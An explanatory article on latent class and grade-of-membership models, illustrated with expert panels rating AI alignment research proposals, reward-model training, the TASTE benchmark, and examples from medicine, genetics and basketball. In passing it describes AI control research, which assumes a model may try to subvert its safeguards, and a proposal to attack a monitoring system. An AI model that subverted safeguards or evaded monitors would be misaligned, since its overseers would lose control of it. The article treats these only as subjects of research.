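# Mixed-membership models for experts who hold views from several research schools

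## Why the grouping of expert raters matters

A mixed-membership model allows each person to belong to several groups at once, in shares that sum to one, such as 70% in one group and 30% in another. Hard clustering assigns each person to a single group. Statisticians use both to infer unobserved groups from patterns in people's answers. The grade-of-membership model, which Woodbury, Clive and Garson introduced in 1978, is an early mixed-membership model for categorical answers.

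Whether a model assigns each expert rater to one group or allows membership in several matters because experts often come from research schools, groups of researchers who share assumptions about which problems matter and which methods work, and many have learned from more than one school. This choice matters in practice in AI safety, where AI systems now do some of the research and developers can use expert ratings to train them to do it better. Much of this research concerns alignment, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

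### Research that no test can check

Some alignment research is easy to score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's guidance. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method recovered. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and after five further days the nine copies reached 0.97. Anthropic chose the problem because it has one objective measure, and warned that most alignment problems are less neat. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures, with the caveat that its results apply to tasks with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools and may not extend to open-ended research.

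Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Reasonable experts may disagree about a fuzzy task because it lacks such criteria. Alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks because researchers cannot safely deploy a highly capable model to find out whether it will take harmful actions once people rely on it. They therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results bear on that question.

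Other sciences have recovered from poor judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in a luminiferous aether until experiment and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can count on the same process, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. They add that reviewers share biases and papers share assumptions. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are much weaker evidence if they all rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Likewise, ten approvals from raters in one school are weaker evidence than ten from raters who reached their views separately.

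*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that empirical alignment research looks much like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that the worst difficulties are in other kinds of work. This seems right for checking whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but less so for choosing which experiment deserves four months of somebody's time. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that are hardest to supervise.

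### Turning expert choices into a reward

Where no test exists, developers can use expert opinion to train a reward model, which learns from human ratings or choices to score new outputs. They can then train an AI system to produce outputs that score highly. Citations are another possible signal, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on them to judge research. But citations arrive late, and members of a large school can cite one another.

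Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two items and picks the better one. Comparisons avoid a familiar trouble with scores, namely that one rater's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4. The standard model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives every item *i* a single number, its score *s*ᵢ, and sets the probability that a rater prefers item *i* to item *j* at

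P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))).

The probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the sum of −log P(chosen item beats rejected item) over all comparisons. In a reward model, a neural network takes an item's text as input and outputs its score *s*. Training adjusts the network to reduce the same sum, and the trained network can then score items no rater has seen.

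Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. They turned each person's ratings into pairs and trained reward models with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that accounts for the gap between the two ratings. On held-out pairs, the models for biology and social science predicted the scientists' preferences 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the field and on whether the scientists were judging novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The best general-purpose reward models stayed close to chance. Peer reviewers of conference papers agreed with each other on 61% of pairs, which is a rough comparison because they were judging different material, but it shows how much experts disagree.

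A reward model trained on many people's ratings blends their tastes. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate model for each of two PhD researchers, each of whom rated 2,000 research ideas. The first researcher's model correctly ordered 76.6% of that researcher's held-out pairs, while the second's correctly ordered 74.7% of the same pairs. On the second researcher's pairs, the matching model scored 80.0% and the other 74.6%. The gaps are small and there were only two raters, but in both cases the model trained on the rater's own ratings did better. Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train an idea generator, so a rater's particular tastes can influence the ideas the AI system proposes.

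Training a separate model for each rater takes a lot of data from each person. If raters fall into schools, a developer could pool the ratings of people who think alike without mixing them with the ratings of people who don't.

### Agendas, schools and people in between

Alignment researchers divide their work into agendas, or lines of research. Four agendas will serve as examples. Their descriptions follow the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, and, for scalable oversight, the benchmark paper discussed below.

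- Interpretability aims to explain what a model computes by taking it apart into components and testing what each one does.
- Scalable oversight develops ways to keep models helpful and honest even when they surpass the people who supervise them.
- AI control starts from the assumption that a model may be trying to subvert its safeguards, and asks how to get useful work from it anyway.
- Agent foundations seeks mathematical and philosophical clarity about ideas such as agency, decision and abstraction.

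An agenda is a subject of research, while a school is a set of convictions that may lead its members to favour several agendas. Suppose one school holds that nobody should trust a model without understanding how it works. Its members tend to favour interpretability and agent foundations. Another school holds that understanding will come too late and that safeguards have to work without it. Its members prefer control, and perhaps some kinds of oversight.

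Noor, an invented researcher, spent four years reverse-engineering neural networks and became convinced that good behaviour in tests cannot rule out a hidden goal. She then spent two years in a control team, where she learned to ask whether a safeguard would hold against a model trying to break it. She gives high marks both to a proposal to trace how a model represents deception and to a proposal to attack a monitoring system and record what gets through. Some of her former colleagues would mark down the second because it leaves the model as opaque as before. Noor's ratings reflect the two sets of assumptions she holds, not confusion or indecision.

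The basic Bradley–Terry model gives each item one score for everybody, so, as *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out, it treats differences between people as noise around an agreed ranking. Suppose ten raters compare the deception proposal with the monitoring proposal. Seven belong wholly to the understanding-first school and always choose the deception proposal. The other three belong wholly to the safeguards-first school and always choose the monitoring proposal. The fitted model puts the deception proposal ahead by log(7/3), or 0.85 points, and predicts that a rater will choose it 70% of the time. It would give the same answer if all ten raters were torn between the proposals and each chose the deception proposal 70% of the time. If three raters came from the understanding-first school and seven from the safeguards-first school,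 the ranking would reverse, even though neither proposal had changed.

With more than two items, the pooled scores still follow a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry learning ranks items by their Borda count when raters differ in ways that its input data doesn't record. An item's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other items. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) accordingly treats fitting a single reward as a hidden way of aggregating opinions. A developer who pools ratings from several schools is in effect holding a vote among whoever happened to join the panel.

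### The TASTE benchmark

The closest real case is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, starting from human-written proposals on control, scalable oversight and "model organisms" (deliberately built examples of misaligned models). The raters were ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them rated each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were on each question. They worked alone at first, then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores.

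Before discussion, a preference taken from one rater's scores matched that of raters outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when counting only judgments that raters made with strong confidence. The confidence filter alone gave 59%, and discussion alone gave 49%. The 68% is based on only 58 comparisons, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

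To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept strong-confidence pairs in which the rater's two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human accuracy at 77%. Many pairs joined proposals from different questions, so often no single held-out researcher had rated both, and the estimate therefore compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where an ordinary comparison was possible, agreement was 83%. The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%.

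The reasons for disagreement bear more directly on research schools. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. Different empirical priors, such as differing expectations about how well a technique would generalise, accounted for 23%. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Misreading by one of the researchers explained 17%, and the rest came from confusing text, gaps in knowledge of earlier work, unclear questions and a mix of other causes. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it is less likely to resolve differences in priors or weighting. In one exchange, a researcher favoured a proposal as the simple first step that the topic needed, while her partner found it unoriginal. They discussed it, agreed to disagree and left their rankings essentially unchanged.

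The 23% and the 21% do not show that the raters belong to different research schools, even though beliefs about which methods work and what makes a problem worth pursuing define a school. In TASTE, Baig and colleagues did not sort the raters into groups or test whether the same people kept ending up on the same side. Ten people who each had their own set of opinions could produce the same percentages. When the AI models were given examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, they often resorted to checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. This is a small hint that individual tastes are stable, but stable tastes need not fall into groups.

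If the raters belonged to different research schools, the way the benchmark was built could have given one school extra weight. All ten raters came from two organisations and did empirical work, so the panel probably included no committed agent-foundations researcher. Raters gave their confidence for each question and could skip areas they did not know well, so the strong-confidence filter may favour people judging work close to their own. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, and four of the ten supplied none. Other raters checked those answers, which gives some protection, but one person's outlook would still have considerable influence on a reward model trained on the same labels.

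Baig and colleagues also could not easily have fitted a separate model to each rater, as TIGER did, because their researchers rated only about 54 proposals each on average, compared with 2,000 in TIGER. With so few ratings per person, some pooling across raters is unavoidable, and a natural way to pool is by school. One simple rule averages the ratings within each school and then averages the schools equally, so that the larger school doesn't count for more than the smaller. This rule requires assigning each rater to a school, and it isn't obvious where Noor belongs. If raters differ by school, should each count as a member of one school or as a blend of several? How much does the answer change the weight given to someone like Noor, or the score of a proposal that draws on both interpretability and control?

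## Belonging to one school, and belonging partly to several

Each way of placing Noor corresponds to a statistical model. In the latent class model, every rater belongs to exactly one school, which is not observed. The grade-of-membership (GoM) model gives every rater a share in each school. Both models use data from a panel of raters who all answer the same questions, such as whether each of ten proposals deserves funding. Yes-or-no answers keep the arithmetic simple, but both models also cover questions with more options.

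### The two formulas

A pure rater is someone who belongs wholly to one school. Both models describe a school by its profile, the pattern of answers expected from its pure raters. Let λₖⱼ be the probability that a pure rater from school *k* says yes to question *j*. The probability of a no is then 1 − λₖⱼ. For a particular rater, *p*ₖⱼ is whichever of these two probabilities matches the answer that rater gave to question *j*.

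Under the latent class model, a single profile produces all of a rater's answers. If a fraction πₖ of raters belongs to school *k*, the probability that a randomly chosen rater gives a particular set of answers is

P(answers) = Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ *p*ₖⱼ.

For each school, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the answers to the separate questions (Π) and weights the product by the school's size. It then adds the weighted products across the schools (Σ).

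Multiplying the probabilities requires local independence, which means that among raters of the same school, one answer carries no information about another. Answers can still correlate strongly across the whole panel. Suppose half the panel belongs to school A, whose members say yes to every question with probability 0.9, and half to school B, whose members say yes with probability 0.1. Half the panel then says yes to any one question. If the answers were unrelated across the panel, 25% would say yes to both of two questions. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%, because a rater who says yes to one question probably belongs to school A and is therefore more likely to say yes to the other.

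Real ratings can violate local independence. The TASTE benchmark contained three proposals for each research question, and a rater who thought a question pointless might mark down all three, whatever her school. Her three ratings would then be correlated, and a fitted model could show a spurious extra group. Local independence also rules out very little by itself. Erosheva (2002), in *Grade of Membership and Latent Structure Models*, cites a 1981 theorem by Suppes and Zanotti that, for any answers with finitely many possible values, some unobserved variable makes them independent. A model becomes testable only with further assumptions, such as a small number of schools or a particular rule for blending them.

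The GoM model supplies such a rule. A rater's membership vector *g* lists her share in each school, and the shares sum to one. Her probability of saying yes to question *j* is

P(yes to *j*, given *g*) = Σₖ *g*ₖ λₖⱼ.

Suppose the understanding-first school approves the deception proposal with probability 0.9, and the safeguards-first school with probability 0.3. For the monitoring proposal, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. If Noor has a share of 0.6 in the understanding-first school and 0.4 in the other, she approves the deception proposal with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the monitoring proposal with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44.

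Local independence now applies to raters with the same shares, so the probability of Noor's whole set of answers is again a product:

P(answers, given *g*) = Πⱼ Σₖ *g*ₖ *p*ₖⱼ.

The probability for a randomly chosen rater is the average of this product over the distribution of *g* in the population. Both formulas combine a sum over schools with a product over questions, but in a different order. In the latent class model, the sum is outside the product, so one school applies to the whole questionnaire, whereas in the GoM model the sum is inside, so the rater's blend of schools applies separately to each question.

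If every rater has a share of 1 in one school and 0 in the rest, the inner sum reduces to one term, from the same school at every question. Averaging over raters then weights each school by the fraction of raters who belong to it, which gives the latent class formula. So the latent class model is a special case of GoM with the same number of schools. Qing (2023), in *WGoM*, shows that the same reduction holds in a more general model, where the shares blend expected scores instead of probabilities. *Covariate-assisted Grade of Membership Models via Shared Latent Geometry* (2026) keeps the 1978 idea of partial membership and adds other data about the same people as further evidence of their shares. For a panel of researchers, such data might include their publications.

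### Two meanings of "60% school A"

Calling a rater "60% school A" can mean that the rater belongs to a single school, and that on the evidence so far there is a 60% chance the school is A and a 40% chance it is B. It can also mean that the rater belongs partly to both, with a share of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. In that case, further evidence would not reveal a single school.

Both readings give the same prediction for a single answer. If the yes-probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the rater says yes with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The predictions differ for two answers. If the 60% expresses uncertainty, the probability of two yeses is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49. If it is a share, the probability is 0.58², or about 0.34.

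The difference comes from what an observer learns from the first answer. When the rater belongs to one unknown school, a yes raises the probability of school A from 0.60 to 0.93, which raises the probability of a second yes to about 0.84. When the rater belongs partly to several schools in known shares, the observer has no hidden school to learn about, so the probability of a second yes stays at 0.58.

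Erosheva (2005), in *Comparing Latent Structures of the Grade of Membership, Rasch, and Latent Class*, treats this as the main distinction between the two models and demonstrates it geometrically. The demonstration plots a rater's probability of saying yes to one question against her probability of saying yes to another. As membership in school A rises from 0 to 1, both models trace the same straight line between the two schools' profiles. They differ once the plot includes joint probabilities, such as the probability of saying yes to both questions. If the rater belongs to one school but we are uncertain which, the line is still straight, but if she belongs partly to both, it becomes a curve along which the two answers are always independent. The line and the curve coincide only if the schools agree on at least one of the questions. Average approval rates therefore cannot show whether 60%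 for school A means uncertainty about a rater's school or partial membership in it, but how each person's answers go together can provide evidence.

Writers on the subject don't always distinguish partial membership from uncertainty about membership. Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard (2007), in *Describing Disability Through Individual-Level Mixture Models for Multivariate Binary Data*, give the example of people with ancestors in several populations. Their genes come from several populations, so they do not belong to one "with some degree of uncertainty". But the same paper traces the GoM model to medicine, where partial membership expressed doubt about a diagnosis. Qing combines the two meanings by describing a membership value as the "probability (i.e., extent)" to which someone belongs to a class.

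A latent class analysis gives each respondent a probability of belonging to each class, but researchers often discard these probabilities. *Patterns of Changes in Oncological Care due to COVID-19*, a survey of nurses and physicians around Hanover, assigned each respondent to the most probable class. This step turns a latent class analysis into hard clustering, so a rater with a 55% chance of belonging to school A counts as a member just as fully as one with a 99% chance.

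### Six yeses out of ten

Suppose the panel judges ten interpretability proposals. Pure members of school A approve each one with probability 0.9, and pure members of school B with probability 0.1. Noor approves six and rejects four.

Under the latent class model, she belongs to either A or B. A pure member of A would give her exact answers with probability 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, and a pure member of B with probability 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 9² = 81. If both schools were equally likely before she answered, the probability that she belongs to A is 81/82, or about 0.99.

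Under the GoM model, if her share in school A is *g*, she answers yes with probability 0.9*g* + 0.1(1 − *g*) = 0.1 + 0.8*g*. The maximum-likelihood estimate of *g* is the value that makes her observed answers most probable. Six yeses out of ten are most probable when the probability of a yes is 0.6, so 0.1 + 0.8*g* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.625.

If she judges 100 such proposals and approves 60, she approves 20 more than she rejects, so the ratio becomes 9²⁰, about 12 billion billion to one in favour of A. The estimated share stays at 0.625 rather than moving towards 1, and the extra answers cut its standard error from about 0.19 to 0.06.

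| Proposals approved | Latent class model: probability of belonging to A | GoM model: estimated share in A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.988 | 0.625 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| 51 of 100 | 0.988 | 0.513 |
| 60 of 100 | almost exactly 1 | 0.625 |

In this example, the class probability depends only on how many more proposals the rater approves than rejects. A rater who approves 51 of 100 and one who approves 6 of 10 both have a margin of two, so each belongs to A with probability 0.988. If the first rater changed two of her approvals to rejections, her probability of belonging to A would fall to 0.012, but her estimated share would fall only from 0.513 to 0.488.

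The near-certainty in the latent class column comes from comparing A with B on the assumption that Noor is a pure member of one of them. Her answers match A poorly, but they match B much worse. A pure member of A would typically approve about nine proposals out of ten, and would approve six or fewer only 1.3% of the time.

The GoM model fits her answers better, partly because the share can be adjusted to fit them. A fairer comparison treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The GoM model then gives six approvals out of ten a probability of about 11%, against 0.6% for the model with two equally likely classes, which favours a blend by a factor of 20. This result comes from one rater and assumes the profiles are known in advance, whereas in a real study the researcher has to estimate them from the same answers.

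A defender of latent classes could reply that the panel may contain a third school, whose members approve 60% of these proposals. Noor would then belong only to that school and be a typical member of it.

### How a blend becomes a set of classes

This reply points to an old disagreement about which model contains the other. In a 1994 book on GoM, Manton, Woodbury and Tolley said the latent class model was nested in theirs, but acknowledged that a latent class model with more classes might fit a data set as well. Haberman, reviewing the book in 1995, suggested instead that GoM is a latent class model with constraints. Erosheva and colleagues show that both were right, because the latent class model is a special case of GoM when there are as many classes as profiles, and GoM is a special case of the latent class model when the number of classes can grow.

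The proof rests on multiplying out brackets. Take two schools and two questions, and let *g* be a rater's share in school A. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the probabilities that a pure member of A gives the rater's answers to the two questions, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the same for B. The GoM probability of both answers is

(*ga*₁ + (1 − *g*)*b*₁) × (*ga*₂ + (1 − *g*)*b*₂)
= *g*²*a*₁*a*₂ + *g*(1 − *g*)*a*₁*b*₂ + *g*(1 − *g*)*b*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *g*)²*b*₁*b*₂.

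The second line has the form of a latent class model with four classes. People in one class answer both questions as members of A, people in another answer both as members of B, and people in the other two take one answer from each school. Averaging the weights over everyone's shares gives the sizes of the four classes.

By Erosheva's representation theorem, any GoM model with *K* profiles and *J* questions gives exactly the same probabilities as a constrained latent class model with *K*ᴶ classes. Each class assigns a school to each question, so two schools and ten questions produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, classes.

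Erosheva gives an example with two profiles and three yes-or-no questions. Pure members of the first profile say yes to the three questions with probabilities 0.08, 0.14 and 0.03, and pure members of the second with probabilities 0.77, 0.96 and 0.90. A class can follow either profile on each question, so there are eight classes. Members of one class follow the first profile on the first two questions and the second profile on the last, so they say yes with probabilities 0.08, 0.14 and 0.90.

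An ordinary latent class model with 1,024 classes and ten questions would have 10,240 yes-probabilities, each free to take any value. The constrained version sets all of them using only 20 probabilities, one for each school and question. The size of a class depends only on how many answers come from each school, so the 1,024 classes have at most 11 different sizes. These classes are not research schools, since an eleventh question would double their number to 2,048 while the panel still contained the same two schools.

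### Whether one model can be truer

The GoM model and its constrained counterpart assign the same probability to any given set of answers, so no panel, however large, could supply answers that favour one over the other. A good fit for GoM therefore does not show that experts are blends of several schools, because the counterpart, in which each expert belongs wholly to one of 1,024 classes, fits equally well.

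Raters' answers can be evidence against a model in which each rater belongs to just one of a few schools. Suppose there are two schools, one whose members approve each proposal with probability 0.9 and one whose members do so with probability 0.1. Most raters should then approve either about nine proposals out of ten or about one. If many approve five or six, two such schools are not enough to explain the answers.

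The answers can also be evidence against a blend. Under GoM, a rater's probability of answering yes to any question is a weighted average of the schools' probabilities, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. Suppose pure members of both schools approve a proposal 20% of the time, while apparent bridging researchers approve it 80% of the time. No mixture of the two schools can produce that 80% rate, so those researchers would look more like a third school. If their rates of answering yes instead fell between the two schools' rates on every question, at roughly the same relative position each time, a blend would be the simpler description.

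Telling the models apart can take a lot of data. In *When Is Membership Graded?*, Dharmawan and Chin (2026) study the case where each person supplies one continuous measurement, the average of a draw from each of two types. They place the two types' means six standard deviations apart and ask how many people a researcher needs to distinguish this population from one in which each person belongs to only one type. They prove that if membership shares are widely spread, the two error rates of any test add up to at least one half for samples of up to about 2,600 people. If the shares cluster more closely around one half, the same result holds for samples of up to about 77,000.

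These numbers do not apply to a panel where each rater answers many questions, because a rater's answers then help us estimate her shares. The difficulty arises because a population of pure members can closely resemble the blends. Dharmawan and Chin construct such a population by moving the two types closer together and making each more varied. On an expert panel, the analogous mistake would be to find two moderate schools where there are really two extreme ones and many people in between.

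When two models fit equally well, a researcher can still choose the more useful description. Erosheva argues for reporting shares, using a result from decision theory about when one observation makes another unnecessary. Anyone who knows a rater's shares can generate her class by drawing a school at random for each question, with the shares as probabilities. Her class doesn't determine her shares, because a list with six answers from A and four from B could come from a share of 0.6, 0.5 or 0.7. Shares also keep the same meaning when questions are added, while the list of classes changes each time.

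### Patients, genomes and documents

Max Woodbury developed the GoM model in the 1970s to classify medical cases. Tolley and Manton credit the model to a 1974 paper by Woodbury and Clive and the 1978 paper with Garson. A patient's symptoms may fit more than one disease, or more than one stage of the same disease, and a single label doesn't show this. Researchers later used the model for depression, schizophrenia and disability in old age. Erosheva and colleagues applied it to survey answers about 16 everyday activities, including dressing, cooking and managing money. Two people who each need help with four activities would get the same score from a simple count, even though their difficulties can be quite different.

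Geneticists developed a very similar model. Pritchard, Stephens and Donnelly (2000), in *Inference of Population Structure Using Multilocus Genotype Data*, describe each population by how common different gene variants are at many places in the genome. Their method can assign a person to one population with some probability, or to two or more jointly, so it covers both meanings of "60% school A". Standard clustering gives each individual one unknown label. The main change, as one of the three later explained in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, was to replace that label with the proportions of the individual's genome that came from each ancestral population.

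Blei, Ng and Jordan applied the idea to text in 2003 with latent Dirichlet allocation, the best-known topic model. A topic is a set of probabilities for words, so "election" and "parliament" might be common in one topic and "protein" in another. The course notes *Topic Models* describe how the model treats each word in a document as the result of two random draws. The first picks a topic according to the document's topic proportions, and the second picks a word from that topic. An article on climate policy can therefore be partly about science and partly about economics.

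| | Person on a panel | Genome | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Answers to questions | Gene variants at many places | Words |
| Pure type | A school's profile | An ancestral population | A topic |
| Shares | Membership in each school | Part inherited from each population | Proportion of each topic |

The analogy between a panel and a document is inexact. A topic model ignores word order and uses one set of word probabilities per topic throughout the document. In a GoM model, each question has its own probabilities, because a school may favor one proposal and oppose the next.

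Political surveys come closer to the case of research schools, because a voter who holds some views from each of two traditions poses much the same problem as a researcher trained in two schools. In *A Mixed-Membership Approach to the Assessment of Political Ideology from Survey Responses*, Gross and Manrique-Vallier (2012) used mixed membership to find typical profiles in people's answers about their basic political outlook.

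In genetics, an ancestry share refers to something physical, the part of a genome that a person inherited from a certain population. Even so, *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots* warns that people often read too much into the shares these programs estimate. Experienced researchers usually check the estimates against methods that make different assumptions. A rater's opinions have no such physical basis, so Noor's share of 0.625 describes the pattern in her answers but not how she arrives at each one.

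## Switching between schools, or standing between them

Noor's answers could fit a 60% share in school A in two ways. She might judge some proposals entirely as school A would and others entirely as school B would. Or she might take a position between the two schools on every proposal, somewhat nearer to A's than to B's. The statistician April Galyardt drew this distinction between switching and standing in between, and Gruhl and Erosheva use it in *A Tale of Two (Types of) Memberships* to choose between two models of blended membership.

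### Fives and ones, or threes

In a simple example, raters score a set of proposals from 1 to 5, and the scores are treated as quantities, so 3 is halfway between 1 and 5. Pure members of school A give every proposal a 5, and pure members of school B give every proposal a 1. A rater who switches evenly between the schools gives about half of the proposals a 5 and the rest a 1, while a rater who stands midway between them gives every proposal a 3. Both average 3, but the switching rater's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the in-between rater's have a standard deviation of 0. If the switching rater's share in school A rose to 0.7, she would give more fives and fewer ones, but she would not give a 3 at any share.

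Yes-or-no answers can't distinguish an expert who switches between schools from one who stands between them. Noor, with a share of 0.6 in the understanding-first school and 0.4 in the safeguards-first school, approves the deception proposal with probability 0.66, between the first school's 0.9 and the second's 0.3. She may follow the first school 60% of the time and the second 40%, or she may stand between them and have a 0.66 chance of approving. A single answer depends only on that probability, which is the same in both cases. Asking many questions doesn't help, because the GoM model draws a school afresh for each question and the probabilities of the separate answers multiply either way. The many classes in the representation theorem of Erosheva and colleagues describe Noor as switching, since each class assigns a school to every question, while her membership vector can describe her as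 standing in between.

The two readings, switching between schools and standing between them, are equivalent for answers that fall into a fixed set of categories. White and Murphy (2016), in *Exponential Family Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering of Multivariate Data*, explain that a blended person's category probabilities are then weighted averages of the profiles' probabilities. They say that for other data, a mixed-membership model describes people who switch. Their example is a 24-hour running race, with a count of the laps each competitor completed in each hour. If runners in one profile keep a steady pace through the night and those in another rest, a runner who switches between the profiles has some hours with many laps and some with hardly any, while a blended runner runs slowly all night.

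Treating the scores 1 to 5 as five categories doesn't accommodate the rater who always gives threes. If members of school A give only fives and members of school B give only ones, then under GoM a rater split evenly between the schools gives a 5 half the time, a 1 half the time and never a 3, because GoM averages the schools' probabilities rather than their scores. A GoM model can describe a rater who gives threes only if pure members of some school give threes too.

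Schoolchildren switch between strategies when they do arithmetic, an example Galyardt uses in *Modeling Student Strategy Usage with Mixed Membership Models* (2012). A child can find 7 + 2 by remembering the answer, counting on from 7, or counting up from 1. According to a 1987 study that Galyardt cites, 99% of children use more than one of these strategies. The strategies take different amounts of time, so a child who remembers some sums and counts out others will answer some faster than others.

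Galyardt fitted a mixed-membership model to the answers and solution times of 255 students finding least common multiples. Some students just multiply the two numbers. For 4 and 6 this gives 24 instead of 12, but for 4 and 5 it gives 20, which is correct, so the answer doesn't reveal the student's method. Similarly, when two schools would rate a proposal alike, the rating doesn't show which school the rater is following. Galyardt also notes that experts and novices both switch strategies, but in different mixtures, so switching alone doesn't show that someone is inexperienced.

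### Two kinds of average

The GoM formula takes a weighted arithmetic average of the schools' probabilities. Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani (2008), in *Statistical Models for Partial Membership*, proposed an alternative, the partial membership model, which multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of the rater's share. If Pₖ(*x*) is the probability that a pure member of school *k* gives the answer *x* to a question, then

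P(*x*, given *g*) = (1/*c*) Πₖ Pₖ(*x*)^(*g*ₖ).

This is a weighted geometric average, and the constant *c* makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. For Noor and the deception proposal, the product for a yes is 0.9^0.6 × 0.3^0.4 = 0.58, and the product for a no is 0.1^0.6 × 0.7^0.4 = 0.22. These sum to 0.80, so her probability of a yes is 0.58/0.80, or about 0.73, compared with 0.66 from the arithmetic average. Like GoM, partial membership reduces to the latent class model if every rater has a share of 1 in one school.

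For yes-or-no answers, taking the geometric average amounts to taking a weighted average of the log-odds. The log-odds of a yes are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of a no. They are 2.20 for the understanding-first school and −0.85 for the safeguards-first school, so partial membership gives 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.98, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

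Suppose scores are quantities, and each school's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread but a different centre. The arithmetic average of the two curves has a hump at each school's centre and describes a rater who switches between schools. The geometric average is a single bell curve between those centres and describes a rater who stands between the schools.

If the spreads differ, the geometric average lies closer to the school whose scores vary less. For example, school A's scores for a proposal might centre on 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and school B's on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. An even blend then centres on 3.6 rather than at the midpoint, 3, because each school is weighted by its share divided by its variance.

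Gruhl and Erosheva simulated data from a mixed membership model and a partial membership model. They gave 1,000 people random shares in three pure types and generated two measurements for each person. The pure types averaged 10, 25 and 40 on one measurement, and 25, 40 and 10 on the other. Under mixed membership, a person can follow one type on one measurement and a different type on the other, so the points formed nine clusters, six of which matched no pure type. Heller and colleagues had also found nine clusters from three types in a similar simulation. Under partial membership, the points formed a continuous cloud.

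When Gruhl and Erosheva made everyone's shares roughly equal, the nine clusters became sharper, while the cloud shrank to a single cluster. When they assigned nearly everyone almost entirely to one type, the two models' plots looked much alike. They conclude that a plot often cannot show how people blend types, so a researcher also has to consider how the data came about.

Gruhl and Erosheva also compared the models for two types of people answering two yes-or-no questions. On one question, members of the first type said yes with probability 0.1 and members of the second with probability 0.8. Someone who is an even blend of the two types says yes with probability 0.45 under mixed membership and 0.40 under partial membership, so the models barely differ. They then lowered the first type's probability in steps. At 0.001, the same person still says yes with probability 0.40 under mixed membership,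 but only 0.06 under partial membership. At zero, partial membership rules out a yes from anyone with any share in the first type, however small.

Gruhl and Erosheva warn that partial membership models may not suit all yes-or-no data. If pure members of one school on an expert panel never approved a certain kind of proposal, the model would predict that a rater with a 1% share in that school never approved one either. This is hard to believe if the rater has spent most of her career in other schools.

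### Basketball players and season averages

Gruhl and Erosheva's real data came from basketball, where a "combo guard" combines the skills of two guard positions. They studied 332 NBA players from the 2010–11 season, using 13 statistics for each, including minutes played, rebounds, steals and shots attempted from various distances. They chose the partial membership model, partly because plots of the data looked more like the continuous patterns that model had produced in their simulations.

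An equally important reason was that the statistics covered a whole season. A player may act as a playmaker in one attack and as a shooter in the next, but season statistics average over this switching and so fall between those of the pure roles. Gruhl and Erosheva think mixed membership would be more appropriate for data on individual actions.

A mixed-membership model of basketball players had five pure types. Chris Paul, widely considered a pure point guard, had 80% of his membership in a type called ball handlers. Three combo guards were split mainly between ball handlers and three-point specialists. An earlier cluster analysis had 13 clusters, including a separate one for combo guards. The mixed-membership model could describe combo guards by their shares in the five types, without giving them a separate category.

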